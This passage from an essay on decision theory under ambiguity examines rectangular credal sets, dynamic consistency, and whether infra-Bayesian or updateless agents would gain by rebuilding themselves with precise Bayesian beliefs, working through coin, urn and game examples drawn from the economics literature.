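The coin agent's set is not rectangular, because each of its hypotheses applies one reward rule to both faces. The smallest rectangular set that contains it adds the hypothesis that COPY applies on heads and REVERSE HEADS on tails, and the hypothesis that REVERSE HEADS applies on heads and COPY on tails. Murphy can then choose a reward rule separately for each face.

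On heads, saying either word now has a worst case of 0, and the 50/50 mixture has a worst case of 0.5. On tails, saying "tails" has a worst case of 0.5. The last column below averages the values for heads and tails.

| Choice on heads (always "tails" on tails) | Guarantee | Worst case over the enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" with probability 3/4 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
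| 50/50 mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best score falls from 0.5 to 0.25 without randomness and from 0.625 to 0.5 with it. The enlargement doesn't change the agent's beliefs after heads, so its behaviour after heads also stays the same, but its plan changes. An agent with trusted randomness now intends from the start to mix 50/50. It no longer wants to bind itself to the 3/4 mixture and would turn down a free device that did so. Under its original hypotheses, that device would still raise its guarantee from 0.5 to 0.625.

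An agent that cannot randomize can also lose. In the variant where saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 under REVERSE HEADS, the agent now plans from the start to name whichever face appears, which guarantees it only 0.3 instead of 0.5.

Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, defend the enlargement as a form of prudence. They treat the credal set as a panel of experts and add new experts until the panel's cautious advice no longer leads to regret. The new experts agree with the original panel about the probabilities of the possible observations, and their beliefs after each observation match those of some original member. Bastianello and colleagues prefer this to relying on one expert because there seems to be no objective way to pick the best. But the new experts can hold views that no original member held. In the coin example,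 they think the reward rule depends on how the coin lands.

The distributions added to make a set rectangular can contradict what the agent knows. Epstein and Schneider consider an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green. The agent thinks the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2, and it will learn whether the drawn ball is green. A bet on blue or green wins with probability 2/3, while a bet on red or green might win with probability as low as 1/2, so the agent prefers to bet on blue or green. Over the smallest rectangular set that contains the agent's original distributions, the worst case for blue or green falls to 4/9 while the worst case for red or green stays at 1/2, so the agent's preference reverses. The enlarged set includes a distribution that gives red a probability of 5/9, although the agent knows that a third of the balls are red.

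Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in this case. They also distinguish the set of probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set it uses to make decisions. The second set may reflect backward induction as well as the agent's beliefs. On that reading, the agent doesn't believe that red might have a probability of 5/9, but it still sacrifices expected utility to protect itself against an urn it knows it doesn't face.

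Lim (2026) objects to such enlargements in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, arguing that an agent's choice of decision rule shouldn't change what it is uncertain about. In a simple version of Lim's example, a policy is equally likely to be harmful or beneficial. Its effect is between −3 and −1 if harmful and between 1 and 3 if beneficial, and the agent is confident that the two possible effects average to zero. Approving the policy is therefore worth exactly 0.

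Now suppose a perfect study will reveal whether the policy is harmful. The agent will then value approval at −3 if it is harmful and at 1 if it is beneficial, for an average of −1. Approving the policy regardless of the result now looks worse than it did without the study, even though the study doesn't change the policy. The original beliefs linked an effect of −3 in one case to an effect of 3 in the other, and evaluating the cases separately ignores that link.

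Lim recommends choosing for the worst case after seeing the data only if averaging the agent's possible later beliefs gives back its original set of beliefs. The coin agent fails this test if we count the face of the coin among the things that determine the agent's payoff, because the averages then include beliefs, absent from the original set, in which the reward rule depends on the coin.

### One order of observations

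A set can be rectangular for one order of observations and not for another. The coin agent's original set is rectangular if the agent learns the reward rule before it sees the coin, since the coin is fair under both rules. The enlarged set is rectangular if the agent sees the coin first, but not if it learns the rule first. Hill points out that only a set containing a single distribution is rectangular for every possible division into observations, at least when every observation must have positive probability. An agent that wanted its set to be rectangular for any order would therefore have to use a single distribution.

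This matters for agents that decide what to investigate. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, object that a theory that restricts the observations cannot analyse problems in which people choose or influence their own information.

Gul and Pesendorfer's alternative agent still looks only forward and uses backward induction, but the order in which it learns things can affect how it values a bet. Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn of blue and green balls in unknown proportion and tosses a fair coin. The agent wins $1 on blue with heads or green with tails. If it learns the ball's colour first, it has an even chance of winning whichever colour was drawn. If it learns the result of the toss first, it is left with a bet on the colour, which an ambiguity-averse agent may value less. The agent has no wish to commit itself, but it can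 assign different values to bets that have the same payoffs in every state.

Games create a further difficulty. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) begins with a two-player game. The second player is almost sure that the first will play R, but allows a probability of up to ε for other moves. These include O, which ends the game before the second player can act, and L, which does not. The second player's move M is worth 101 to them after R and 0 after L, while the alternative is worth 100 after R and 101 after L.

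Before the game, the second player's worst case is O, which its choices can't affect, so it plans to play M. If it gets to move, it knows that O didn't happen, and L becomes the worst case. If ε is above 1/102, it then switches to playing M with a probability of only 1/102. With a rectangular set, it plans to do this from the start, because Murphy can then put the full probability ε on O and again on L.

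Aryal and Stauber then add a third player who shares the second player's beliefs about the first. If the third player treats the other two players' moves as independent, a set that is rectangular for what the second player observes cannot also be rectangular for what the third observes, so the third player's plans will be inconsistent for some payoffs. The players can avoid this only by holding different beliefs about the same opponent or by playing a more restricted class of games.

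### Planning around a later self

An agent that uses sophisticated choice leaves its credal set as it is and accepts that its later self will disagree with it. Ulysses chose this way when he had himself tied to the mast. The agent chooses "the best plan among those [s]he will actually follow", a phrase Siniscalchi takes from the economist Robert Strotz, and pays for a binding device if the price is low enough.

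Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider such an agent irrational because it may refuse free information. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that their example changes two things at once, because an agent that accepts the information will also make its later choice by its updated beliefs instead of its original ones. The agent might therefore refuse in order to control that choice. Similarly, preferring an even chance of 10 or 0 to a sure 2 doesn't show that someone likes risk, because the gamble also pays more on average. To isolate the agent's attitude to information, we would have to let it commit to a plan whether or not it accepts the information. Information could then never hurt, since the agent could commit to ignoring it.

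Siniscalchi modifies the example to show the two effects separately. An urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent can bet on "black or yellow" or on red alone, for a prize of 10. Without further information, the first bet guarantees 10/3 and the second guarantees nothing. If the agent first learns whether the ball is yellow, it can plan to bet on "black or yellow" if it is and on red if it isn't. This plan wins on red and yellow, so it guarantees 20/3. But once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it prefers the "black or yellow" bet, which can now win only on black, so the policy it actually follows guarantees only 10/3. The information therefore raises the guarantee by 10/3 only if the agent can commit to its plan.

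Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that an agent should abandon a decision model whose advice it rejects on reflection. But if the agent's preferences still conflict over time after it has reflected, Siniscalchi sees no general principle of rationality that requires it to be embarrassed. On this account, critics who insist on dynamic consistency are expressing a preference of their own.

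This is a good defence of people with such preferences, but it doesn't make the agent reflectively stable. Siniscalchi characterizes sophisticated choice by how the agent ranks whole decision trees, and the agent can prefer a tree with fewer later options. If it can edit its own code, it then has a reason to remove the options its later self would misuse, which turns the tree it faces into the one it prefers. An inconsistent agent can therefore use sophisticated choice to decide how to act while it is unable to change itself.

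### What the agent expects to learn

Hill applies dynamic consistency only to the observations the agent thinks it might make. If the agent would find one option at least as good as another after every such observation, and better after at least one, it must prefer that option now. Hill proves that for any sets of beliefs the agent thinks it might later hold, some imprecise starting set is consistent with them.

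Hill also shows that if an agent expects to learn which one of several mutually exclusive events has occurred, and nothing else, consistency requires its starting set to be rectangular for those events. A consistent agent whose set isn't rectangular must therefore expect to learn something else. Hill concludes that many apparent inconsistencies are modelling mistakes, in which a theorist combines the beliefs an agent held before it knew what it would observe with observations it was told about later. Rectangularity would then follow from knowing the decision tree, rather than being an extra restriction the agent accepts in order to be consistent.

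This is why, on Hill's account, an offer to uncover the coin changes the agent's beliefs about the reward rules. Hill compares the choice of whether to look with a worker's choice of effort. The worker's chance of a reward depends on effort, so it makes sense to judge each contract by the probabilities for the effort chosen. The comparison is weak on the key point, because effort changes the chance of success, but looking at a coin doesn't change a reward rule that someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope the day before.

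The agent's original set still violates Hill's condition if the agent is unsure whether it will see the coin. A bet that pays 1 if the coin shows heads under COPY or tails under REVERSE HEADS has an expected utility of 0.5 under both rules, so the agent values it the same as a sure 0.5. Suppose the agent thinks it might see heads, tails or nothing. If it sees nothing, the two remain tied. If it sees either face and updates prior by prior, the bet's worst case drops to 0 and the sure 0.5 is better. Hill's condition then requires the sure 0.5 to be better now, but the original set makes them equal. This happens however small a chance the agent thinks it has of seeing the coin, so the conflict is not simply the result of a theorist choosing the wrong events.

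### When the adversary moves

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, trace the conflict to the timing of the adversary's move. They treat worst-case choice as a game against a bookie, who plays the part of Murphy. If the bookie picks a distribution from the credal set before the observation, the agent does best by following the plan with the best guarantee. If the bookie picks after the observation, the agent does best by updating prior by prior and then choosing. Within either game, the best strategy is the same before and after the observation, so an agent that abandons its plan acts as though it had switched from the first game to the second.

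For example, an agent must predict whether a quantity Y is 0 or 1, knowing that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. It first sees another quantity, X, but knows nothing about how X and Y are related. If the bookie has already fixed the relationship, the agent should ignore X and always predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. If the bookie can fix the relationship after seeing X, the agent can do no better than guess at random, which is wrong half the time. Seeing X makes the agent worse off in the second game because the bookie sees it too. An agent that updates prior by prior will guess at random whatever value X takes, and it knows this in advance.

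Grünwald and Halpern show that rectangularity is enough to make the later choice agree with the original plan, but isn't always necessary. One of their examples has the same belief structure as the coin example, with a fair coin and an unrelated unknown quantity. The agent's losses depend only on the unknown quantity, so it faces the same problem after heads as after tails, and the choices it makes after updating also form an optimal plan. The coin agent's later choice departs from its original plan because its payoffs under the two reward rules differ between heads and tails.

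If the coin agent can randomize, its best plan depends on whether Murphy sees the coin, the agent's random draw, or both before picking a reward rule.

| What Murphy sees first | Best choice on heads (always "tails" on tails) | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "tails" with probability 3/4 | 0.625 |
| The random draw | "tails" | 0.5 |
| The coin | 50/50 mixture | 0.5 |
| Both | Either word | 0.25 |

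If an opponent picks the reward rule after seeing the coin, the 50/50 mixture is correct and the 3/4 mixture was a mistake from the beginning. If the rule was already in the envelope, the agent should carry out its original plan after seeing heads. The agent can't tell which case it is in from what it expects to observe, since it sees the coin in both.

Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that most agents face no bookie and do not know the true distribution. If, for all the agent knows, the reward rule could depend on the coin, the rectangular set describes its uncertainty correctly and forward-looking evaluation does not lower its guarantee. If the agent knows that the same rule applies to both faces, enlarging the set makes it give up 0.125 of its guarantee to protect against a possibility it has already ruled out.

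## Would the agent still gain by becoming precise?

The coin agent that updates prior by prior would pay up to 0.125 to be rebuilt. The forecast that agents end up with precise beliefs starts from that willingness to pay. An infra-Bayesian or updateless agent with the best policy agrees with its later self's choices. It might still want to become a precise agent for some other reason, so we need a test that any proposed change has to pass.

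### Scoring possible successors

An agent that can rewrite itself is choosing a successor, and if it leaves its code alone, it chooses a successor identical to itself. The agent scores a successor s at G(π_s), where π_s is the policy s would follow and G(π) is the guarantee of a policy π.

Suppose the agent already follows a policy π* with the highest guarantee. Any successor follows some policy, and no policy has a higher guarantee than π*, so

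G(π_s) ≤ G(π*) for every successor s.

The agent scores itself at G(π*), so it gains nothing from switching to any successor, precise or not, and is worse off if switching carries any penalty. An updateless agent can repeat this argument whenever it is offered a change. An infra-Bayesian agent can too, as long as its update doesn't fail, because its updated scores are the original guarantees in different units.

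The argument requires G(π_s) to capture everything that matters about a successor. Other people and machines must respond only to what the successor does or would do, not to its beliefs. Thinking must take no time or other resources, so that the agent can always find π* and two successors with the same policy use the same resources. The agent must also keep its original hypotheses and utilities, since a new hypothesis could make another policy best.

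An agent with a worse policy can gain from a change. For example, the infra-Bayesian agent that is stuck always saying "heads" would gain 0.25 by handing over to a precise successor that always says "tails".

### Precise successors for the coin

Suppose a successor assigns probability w to COPY and 1 − w to REVERSE HEADS. Heads has probability one half under both rules, so seeing the coin doesn't change w. On heads, saying "heads" is worth w and saying "tails" is worth 1 − w. On tails, saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0.5w and saying "heads" is worth 0.5 − 0.5w, so the successor says "tails" whenever w is above 0.

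| Successor | Guarantee without randomness | Guarantee with trusted randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian or updateless, with the best policy | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Precise, w between 0 and 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Precise, w = 1/2 | 0.25 or 0.5 | anything from 0.25 to 0.625 |
| Precise, w above 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without randomness, a successor with w between 0 and 1/2 always says "tails", as the agent already does, so the agent neither gains nor loses by switching. Switching is slightly risky at the edge, w = 0, because that successor is indifferent on tails and might say "heads" there, which would reduce the guarantee to 0.

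With trusted randomness, most precise successors are worse than the agent they would replace. Unless w is exactly 1/2, on heads the successor prefers saying one of the two words to any mixture of them. At w = 1/2 it values every mixture equally, so it might play the 3/4 mixture, or it might say "heads" every time, which guarantees 0.25. Its designer could add a rule that breaks ties in favour of the best worst case, but then the successor would need the credal set again.

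Aryal and colleagues describe a similar situation with two levers. The chance that a lever pays 1 can change every round for unknown reasons, but it stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the experiment had priors concentrated on single corners of the allowed range, and some of them chose the first lever. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second lever, but they object that the ranges alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian agent should use.

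Two agents can also agree on the first pull but follow different policies. A successor that had a uniform prior and treated the chances as fixed would learn from its results, and a bad run on the second lever could make it switch to the first just when the first lever's chance of reward was only 0.3.

### A distribution that fits the policy

The weight of 1/2 in the coin example minimizes the highest expected utility that any policy can have. For each weight w, that highest expected utility is 0.75 − 0.25w for w up to 1/2 and 0.25 + 0.75w after that, so its minimum is 0.625. This minimum equals the best expected utility that a policy can guarantee. The minimax theorem of game theory establishes this equality for finite problems in which the agent can randomize and its set of distributions is closed and convex. The distribution at the minimum is called least favourable.

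π* is therefore a best choice for a precise agent with the least favourable distribution, since its expected utility is at least 0.625 under every distribution in the set and no policy can exceed 0.625 under this one. *What finite additivity can add to decision theory* proves a much more general result, that whenever losses have a lower bound, there is a least favourable prior under which every policy with the best worst case is a best choice.

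So a precise distribution can rationalize what the agent does, but that gives the agent no reason to adopt it. The distribution depends on the payoffs as well as the evidence. In the variant where saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 under REVERSE HEADS, the least favourable weight on COPY falls from 1/2 to 9/19, although the evidence about which rule is in force hasn't changed. A successor that had settled on 1/2 would now value "heads" on heads at 0.55 and "tails" at 0.5. It would name whichever face appeared and guarantee itself 0.3, when it could have guaranteed about 0.63. It could avoid this by computing a new distribution for every problem, but then it would be a worst-case agent that used distributions as a step in its calculations.

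If the agent cannot randomize, there may be no suitable distribution. In urn B, the chance of black is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a winning bet on either colour pays $100. Either bet guarantees an expected payoff of only $40, so if the worst-case agent can take a sure $45 instead, it does. A precise agent would bet, because it must give one colour a probability of at least one half, which makes a bet on that colour worth at least $50 to it. Every precise successor would therefore lower the guarantee from $45 to $40.

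An infradistribution can rationalize this choice. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in some. The complete class theorem from statistics provides a distribution that makes any Pareto-optimal policy a best choice, provided that agents can randomize. Diffractor and Vanessa prove a counterpart for deterministic policies. Let f_π(s) be the expected payoff of a Pareto-optimal policy π in state s, and score every policy π′ by

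h(π′) = the minimum, over all states s, of f_π′(s) − f_π(s).

The policy π scores 0, and any policy with different payoffs scores below 0 because it does worse than π in at least one state. This scoring function is concave and monotone, and after normalization it comes from an infradistribution that makes π strictly best. For urn B, if the states are the two extreme chances of black, the sure $45 scores 0 and each bet scores −5.

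The theorem also covers bad choices. If the coin agent has trusted randomness, always saying "tails" is still Pareto-optimal, so under some infradistribution it scores 0 while the 3/4 mixture scores −0.125. Under the agent's original hypotheses, always saying "tails" would give up 0.125. A policy's fit with some set of beliefs, precise or infra-Bayesian, is therefore weak evidence that an agent should hold those beliefs.

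### Cheaper calculations

Real agents need computation to think, and precise agents can often manage with less. With a series of coin tosses, for example, a precise agent can judge each situation separately instead of comparing complete policies.

With two reward rules, finding the least favourable distribution means finding a single number, w. The highest available expected utility is a bowl-shaped function of w, so the agent can narrow down its lowest point quickly. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) uses the same idea to choose among several treatments after a single randomized trial. Its rule minimizes the largest shortfall from the best treatment. With more than two treatments, this rule is usually too hard to compute directly, so the paper treats the problem as a game in which nature picks the least favourable prior and the decision maker gives the best Bayesian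 response. That response is unique and deterministic, so the ties that cause problems for the coin agent don't arise.

Suppose the worst-case design takes more resources to run than a precise successor, and that this lowers its payoff by k. With trusted randomness, the agent gains by switching to a precise successor that always says "tails" once k exceeds 0.125. Without randomness, both designs guarantee the same payoff, so any k above zero is enough, and the result about successors is fragile. But the successor that takes the fewest resources is a program that has no beliefs and answers "tails" to everything, so saving resources doesn't favour precise beliefs in particular.

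There are also ways to reduce the computation that imprecise beliefs require. *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities* (Wheeler 2021) describes complicated inference as the traditional problem with imprecise probability, and reports progress from no longer treating sets of probabilities as fundamental. The agent that Aryal and colleagues built stores only the corners of its set of a-measures. Before normalization, the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never adds corners to the list.

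Kosoy argues that the computational problem is worse for precise agents when the world is larger than they are. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan asked why an agent shouldn't just put a probability distribution over its credal set. Kosoy replied that the average would again be a single distribution, simple enough for the agent to compute. A precise agent that knows only that every other bit in a sequence is 0 would have to make definite predictions about the remaining bits, even if no computer could generate them. Kosoy calls this a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity.

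Both arguments can be right because they concern different tasks. A precise distribution can be an efficient tool for a small, well-defined problem, such as a trial with four treatments, and the agent can discard it afterwards. That efficiency on small problems doesn't justify the much larger commitment to a single distribution over everything.

### Inspectors, designers and competitors

The argument about successors still holds when others can predict the agent, as long as they respond to its policy. Aryal and colleagues tested a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. The predictor sees the agent's probability of taking only the closed box. Taking only that box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the infra-Bayesian agent switches to it at that threshold. The predictor would treat two agents with the same policy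 identically, so they would earn the same amount.

In the AXRP interview, Kosoy attributes to Yudkowsky a similar condition, that the outcome of a fair problem may depend on what an agent does but not on the algorithm that led it there. Without some such condition, anyone can invent a problem that punishes a chosen kind of agent. For example, suppose an inspector reads the coin agent's code and pays 0.2 to any agent with a single distribution. A precise successor that always says "tails" would then have a guarantee of 0.7, compared with the current agent's 0.625, so the agent should switch. If the inspector rewarded credal sets instead, a precise agent would have a similar reason to switch the other way, so the direction of the pressure that readable code creates depends on who reads it.

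A population of agents could also become more precise for reasons other than an agent's own wish to change. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* distinguishes an agent's incentive to reform itself from the incentives on whatever process creates it and from the advantage that coherent agents may have over others. The successor test covers only the first. Suppose COPY is in force nine times out of ten. An agent that names whichever face appears earns 0.925 on average, and the 3/4 mixture earns 0.625. A developer who keeps the agent with the highest earnings will keep the first one, even if the second had no wish to change.

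In the experiments by Aryal and colleagues where one lever could carry a hidden risk of losing 1,000, selection could favour either the Bayesian or the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, a correctly informed Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 1.5%, compared with zero for the infra-Bayesian agent, but still had much lower median regret. When 99% were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected safety had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. Such selection favours agents with the right prior, which most precise agents don't have. A developer who knows how often COPY applies could also give that information to the worst-case agent, whose credal set would then shrink towards the same distribution. The agent would then have a good reason to become precise, but that reason would come from evidence rather than consistency.

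### When nothing the agent does matters

If we add a third hypothesis to the coin example, DOOM, under which every answer earns 0, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about all three, then every policy has a guarantee of 0. The agent still gains nothing by becoming precise, but it would be equally willing to become an agent that always gave the wrong answer. It passes the successor test only because every possible successor has the same guarantee.

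The problem gets worse if DOOM is slightly less hopeless. Suppose it pays 0.01 for saying "heads" when the coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise. Saying "heads" in that case raises the agent's guarantee from 0 to 0.005, so the agent gives up its chance of a good result under REVERSE HEADS for that tiny gain. By its own scoring, it would also resist a successor that chose more sensibly.

The prior weights that infra-Bayesian agents give their hypotheses usually prevent this. If the original version of DOOM has 5% of the weight and the old credal set has 95%, DOOM adds the same amount to every score, so the agent can ignore it. The gain from replacing prior-by-prior updating with the best policy falls only from 0.125 to about 0.119. With the second version of DOOM, the 0.01 is too small to affect the choice.

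This remedy makes the agent partly precise. It can assign a number to how seriously to take DOOM without assigning probabilities to the two reward rules. But it needs grounds for the 5%, and without them the original problem returns.

### An alternative to Bayesian coherence

*Optimized agent appears coherent* gives the general case for expecting advanced agents to look Bayesian. In one of its examples, a person prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefers a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million, as most people do. A switch set to A gives this person the 10% chance, and set to B it gives the 9% chance, so the person pays a penny to move it from A to B. A first roll of a die then shows whether a prize is still possible. If it is, A now means a sure $1 million and B means a 90% chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to move the switch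 back.

Optimization strong enough to produce an advanced agent should remove waste like this, but the agent doesn't need a single probability distribution to avoid it. Any agent that compares complete policies will see that leaving the switch at A leads to the same prizes as moving it and moving it back, and saves the pennies. More generally, if doing nothing is an option with a guarantee of 0, an agent that follows the policy with the best guarantee can't accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money, because such a series has a negative guarantee.

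The essay holds that no rival to probability theory and expected utility has comparable support from coherence arguments. But it allows that some highly optimized or reflectively stable minds might depart from Bayesianism, and that there might be a better alternative that people haven't found yet. Kosoy reportedly regards infra-Bayesianism as one such alternative.

The successor test partly supports this view. An agent that takes the sure $45 over either bet on urn B is not maximizing expected utility under any distribution, yet by its own scoring it has no reason to change. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every reflectively stable agent must be Bayesian, at least under the test's assumptions. It doesn't contradict the weaker claim that optimized agents will stop wasting money in ways that people can predict.

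A precise agent is stable as well. One that gives COPY a weight of 0.3 expects 0.675 from always saying "tails" and 0.625 from the 3/4 mixture, so it would refuse to become the worst-case agent. Each kind of agent judges the other by its own standard and stays as it is. If the assumptions hold, reflection alone doesn't move agents towards either design, and a system's final design depends on its initial design and on what its developers select for. The infra-Bayesian alternative is also an ideal that existing systems may not come close to. The essay notes that perfect coherence demands too much of any limited agent, and the same is true of finding the best policy.

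### Earned or built in

Stability would be less impressive if the designers had simply redefined what the later agent wants, and there is some reason to suspect they did. As Kosoy points out in the AXRP interview, the infra-Bayesian update, unlike Bayes' rule, depends on the agent's utility function and its plan for the other branch. After heads, a Bayesian agent can justify its choice by giving its probabilities for the two reward rules and the payoffs still available, but the infra-Bayesian agent must also mention what it would have earned on tails.

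A designer could make any agent stable by giving it no desire except to carry out its plan, but such an agent would stick to a bad plan as firmly as to a good one. The infra-Bayesian agent can correct a bad plan because it has inherited a standard for judging plans. Suppose its plan was to name whichever face appeared, which guarantees 0.25. After heads, its updated scores are 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so it drops that part of the plan and raises its guarantee to 0.5.

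A Bayesian agent, too, inherits its earlier weights. If a precise agent raised its weight on COPY from 0.3 to 0.6 on seeing heads, it would abandon its plan to say "tails". Bayes' rule forbids this change because heads was equally likely under both reward rules. Even someone who doesn't care about keeping to plans would find this plausible, since the coin is no evidence about the reward rule. The infra-Bayesian offset has no such independent support and is justified mainly by the fact that it preserves the original ranking.

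Filan asked Kosoy what people should do if they convert to infra-Bayesianism in middle age. Kosoy hadn't considered the question before, but suggested choosing as though they had been infra-Bayesian since birth and had for some reason acted differently, with their earlier choices now fixed. Converts who did this would be adopting a point of view that their earlier selves never held. They can't be keeping a promise, because they never made an infra-Bayesian plan.

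Built-in stability is not a problem for AI developers, who choose what the system values anyway and may want its later choices to follow from a standard they could examine at the start. The stability result is weaker as an argument about rationality, because a forward-looking agent that has just seen heads can accept the proof and still ask why it should care what the payoff would have been if the coin had landed tails.

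## Should outcomes that can no longer happen count?

Infra-Bayesian and updateless agents let the payoff after tails influence which word they say after heads. When Diffractor and Kosoy published the coin example on LessWrong, a reader sided with the later self, which is indifferent between the two words after heads. The reader argued that one could just as well trust that judgement and conclude that the earlier self was wrong.

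The reader also came up with the variant in which saying "heads" on heads earns 0.1 under REVERSE HEADS, and thought "heads" was the better choice once the coin had landed heads. Anyone who looks only at the worst case from that point on has to agree, although the original plan was to say "tails".

### Scoring outcomes instead of policies

The reader also asked why Murphy picks only the reward rule and not how the coin lands. If an agent always says "tails", its worst outcome is heads under COPY, where it earns nothing.

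Scoring each policy by its worst single outcome would remove the conflict in the variant. Naming whichever face appears never earns less than 0.1, while every other deterministic policy can earn 0. So the agent would plan to say "heads" on heads, and would still want to after seeing heads. In general, a plan's score would be the lower of its worst outcome on heads and its worst outcome on tails, so raising either one never lowers the plan's score.

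However, this agent ignores probabilities that it knows. It would turn down a bet that wins $1,000 with 99% probability and otherwise loses $1. One reply on LessWrong was that such an agent would put all its effort into avoiding the worst outcome. Taking the worst case over expected utilities instead favours policies that do acceptably on average under every hypothesis. That is a good reason to average over the two faces of a coin known to be fair, but averaging also brings the payoff on tails into the calculation.

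### Whether Bayes' rule needs the same defence

Kosoy replied that the same objection applies to Bayesian agents, since if priors are subjective, one can also ask why an agent's present beliefs should follow from its past beliefs by Bayes' rule. Kosoy finds it more useful to ask what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions, for example by building the later self. An earlier self with precise beliefs would then insist on Bayes' rule, and one with a credal set would insist on the infra-Bayesian update. Hanany and Klibanoff likewise call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating. If an agent with precise beliefs must have a single distribution after each event, dynamic consistency requires the distribution given by Bayes' rule.

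The parallel holds for what an earlier self would impose, but is weaker on what the later self has reason to do. To see the difference, suppose the agent would earn c on tails under COPY and d under REVERSE HEADS. For a precise agent, these payoffs cancel. For a worst-case agent with trusted randomness, the best probability of saying "tails" on heads is

q = (1 + c − d)/2,

as long as c and d differ by at most 1. In the original example, c is 1 and d is 0.5, which gives the 3/4 mixture. If the two payoffs were equal, the best choice would be 50/50, and if c were 1 and d were 0, the agent should always say "tails". A Bayesian agent can therefore carry out its earlier self's wishes without thinking about tails at all, but a worst-case agent cannot.

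The formula also narrows the objection, because c and d affect the choice on heads only through their difference. Adding the same large prize on tails under both rules would leave that choice unchanged. The reward rule connects the two branches, and the agent still doesn't know which rule is in force after it has seen heads. The values on tails measure how well its policy was doing under two hypotheses that are both still possible. A critic can answer that the agent will never collect those values. If the rule is COPY, an agent that says "tails" on heads earns nothing, and the 1 it would have earned on tails doesn't make up for that.

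Another reply to the reader brought up counterfactual mugging, in which Omega asks for $100 because a coin landed the wrong way. It asked whether the reader would pay in a single game, whether they would pay in a repeated game, and whether they would buy a commitment device beforehand. Repetition also matters a lot in the coin example. Suppose one sealed reward rule applies to 1,000 tosses and the agent learns its earnings only at the end. After the first toss lands heads, about half of the remaining tosses will land tails, so even a forward-looking agent counts the payoffs on tails. By its calculation, using the 3/4 mixture throughout has a worst case only 0.25 below the best available, out of a total of about 625. With a single toss, the same 0.25 is half of what the agent could secure after heads. The objection is therefore strongest when the agent chooses only once.

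### Risks already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends agents that let ruled-out branches count. Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, quote the argument that such an agent regards a risk that didn't materialize as gone "in the sense of having been consumed", not as irrelevant. The risk can still affect what the agent prefers now, just as yesterday's dinner can affect what someone wants for lunch.

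In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son argues that she should toss again, because she still prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance. Gul and Lantto think that these cases depend on fairness and may matter less for a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. But Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that concerns about dynamic inconsistency apply to preferences for fairness as well as to ambiguity aversion. A critic who calls the coin agent irrational for being dynamically inconsistent therefore needs to explain whether the mother is irrational too.

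The son's argument also works against a worst-case agent that doesn't care about fairness. In urn B, a bet on either colour is worth $40 at worst, and tossing a fair coin to choose the colour raises this to $50. If the toss selects black, a forward-looking agent then values the bet on black at $40 and a new toss at $50, so it tosses again and keeps tossing for as long as it is allowed to.

An agent that keeps off-branch values remembers that it would have bet on red if the coin had landed the other way. When the agent counts that branch, betting on black completes a plan that guarantees $50. Tossing again would raise the overall chance of betting on red to 3/4 and guarantee only $45, so the agent bets on black. Without some memory of the other branch, it could choose a hedge but never carry it out.

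Gul and Lantto have a stronger reply to Machina, which they call weak consequentialism. If an agent has borne a risk and can still choose what it originally judged best, with no new options, then that choice must still be optimal. In urn B, the agent can still toss a coin after the first toss has picked black, so tossing again should be at least as good as taking the bet. But the agent with off-branch values values the bet at $50 and tossing again at $45.

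This condition rules out the preference for hedging, even though it sounds reasonable. Gul and Lantto study lotteries with known probabilities and agents whose choices fit a single ranking of them. They prove that, given continuity and a preference for better prizes, such an agent satisfies weak consequentialism exactly when it satisfies betweenness. Betweenness means that an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. A worst-case agent violates the corresponding condition for bets on urn B, because it values each bet at $40 and the mixture at $50.

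Gul and Lantto show that betweenness is also equivalent to a condition that lets an agent solve a problem one branch at a time. Under this condition, if a commuter's best plans include "drive if it rains, bike if it is sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it is sunny", then "drive if it rains, walk if it is sunny" must also be a best plan. Preferring the hedge in urn B breaks this rule. Betting on black if the coin lands heads and on red if it lands tails guarantees $50, and so does the reverse. But combining the black parts of the two plans gives a bet on black either way, which guarantees only $40. Accepting the hedge therefore means accepting that its parts can't be judged separately, and anyone who thinks they can be has a reason to reject it.

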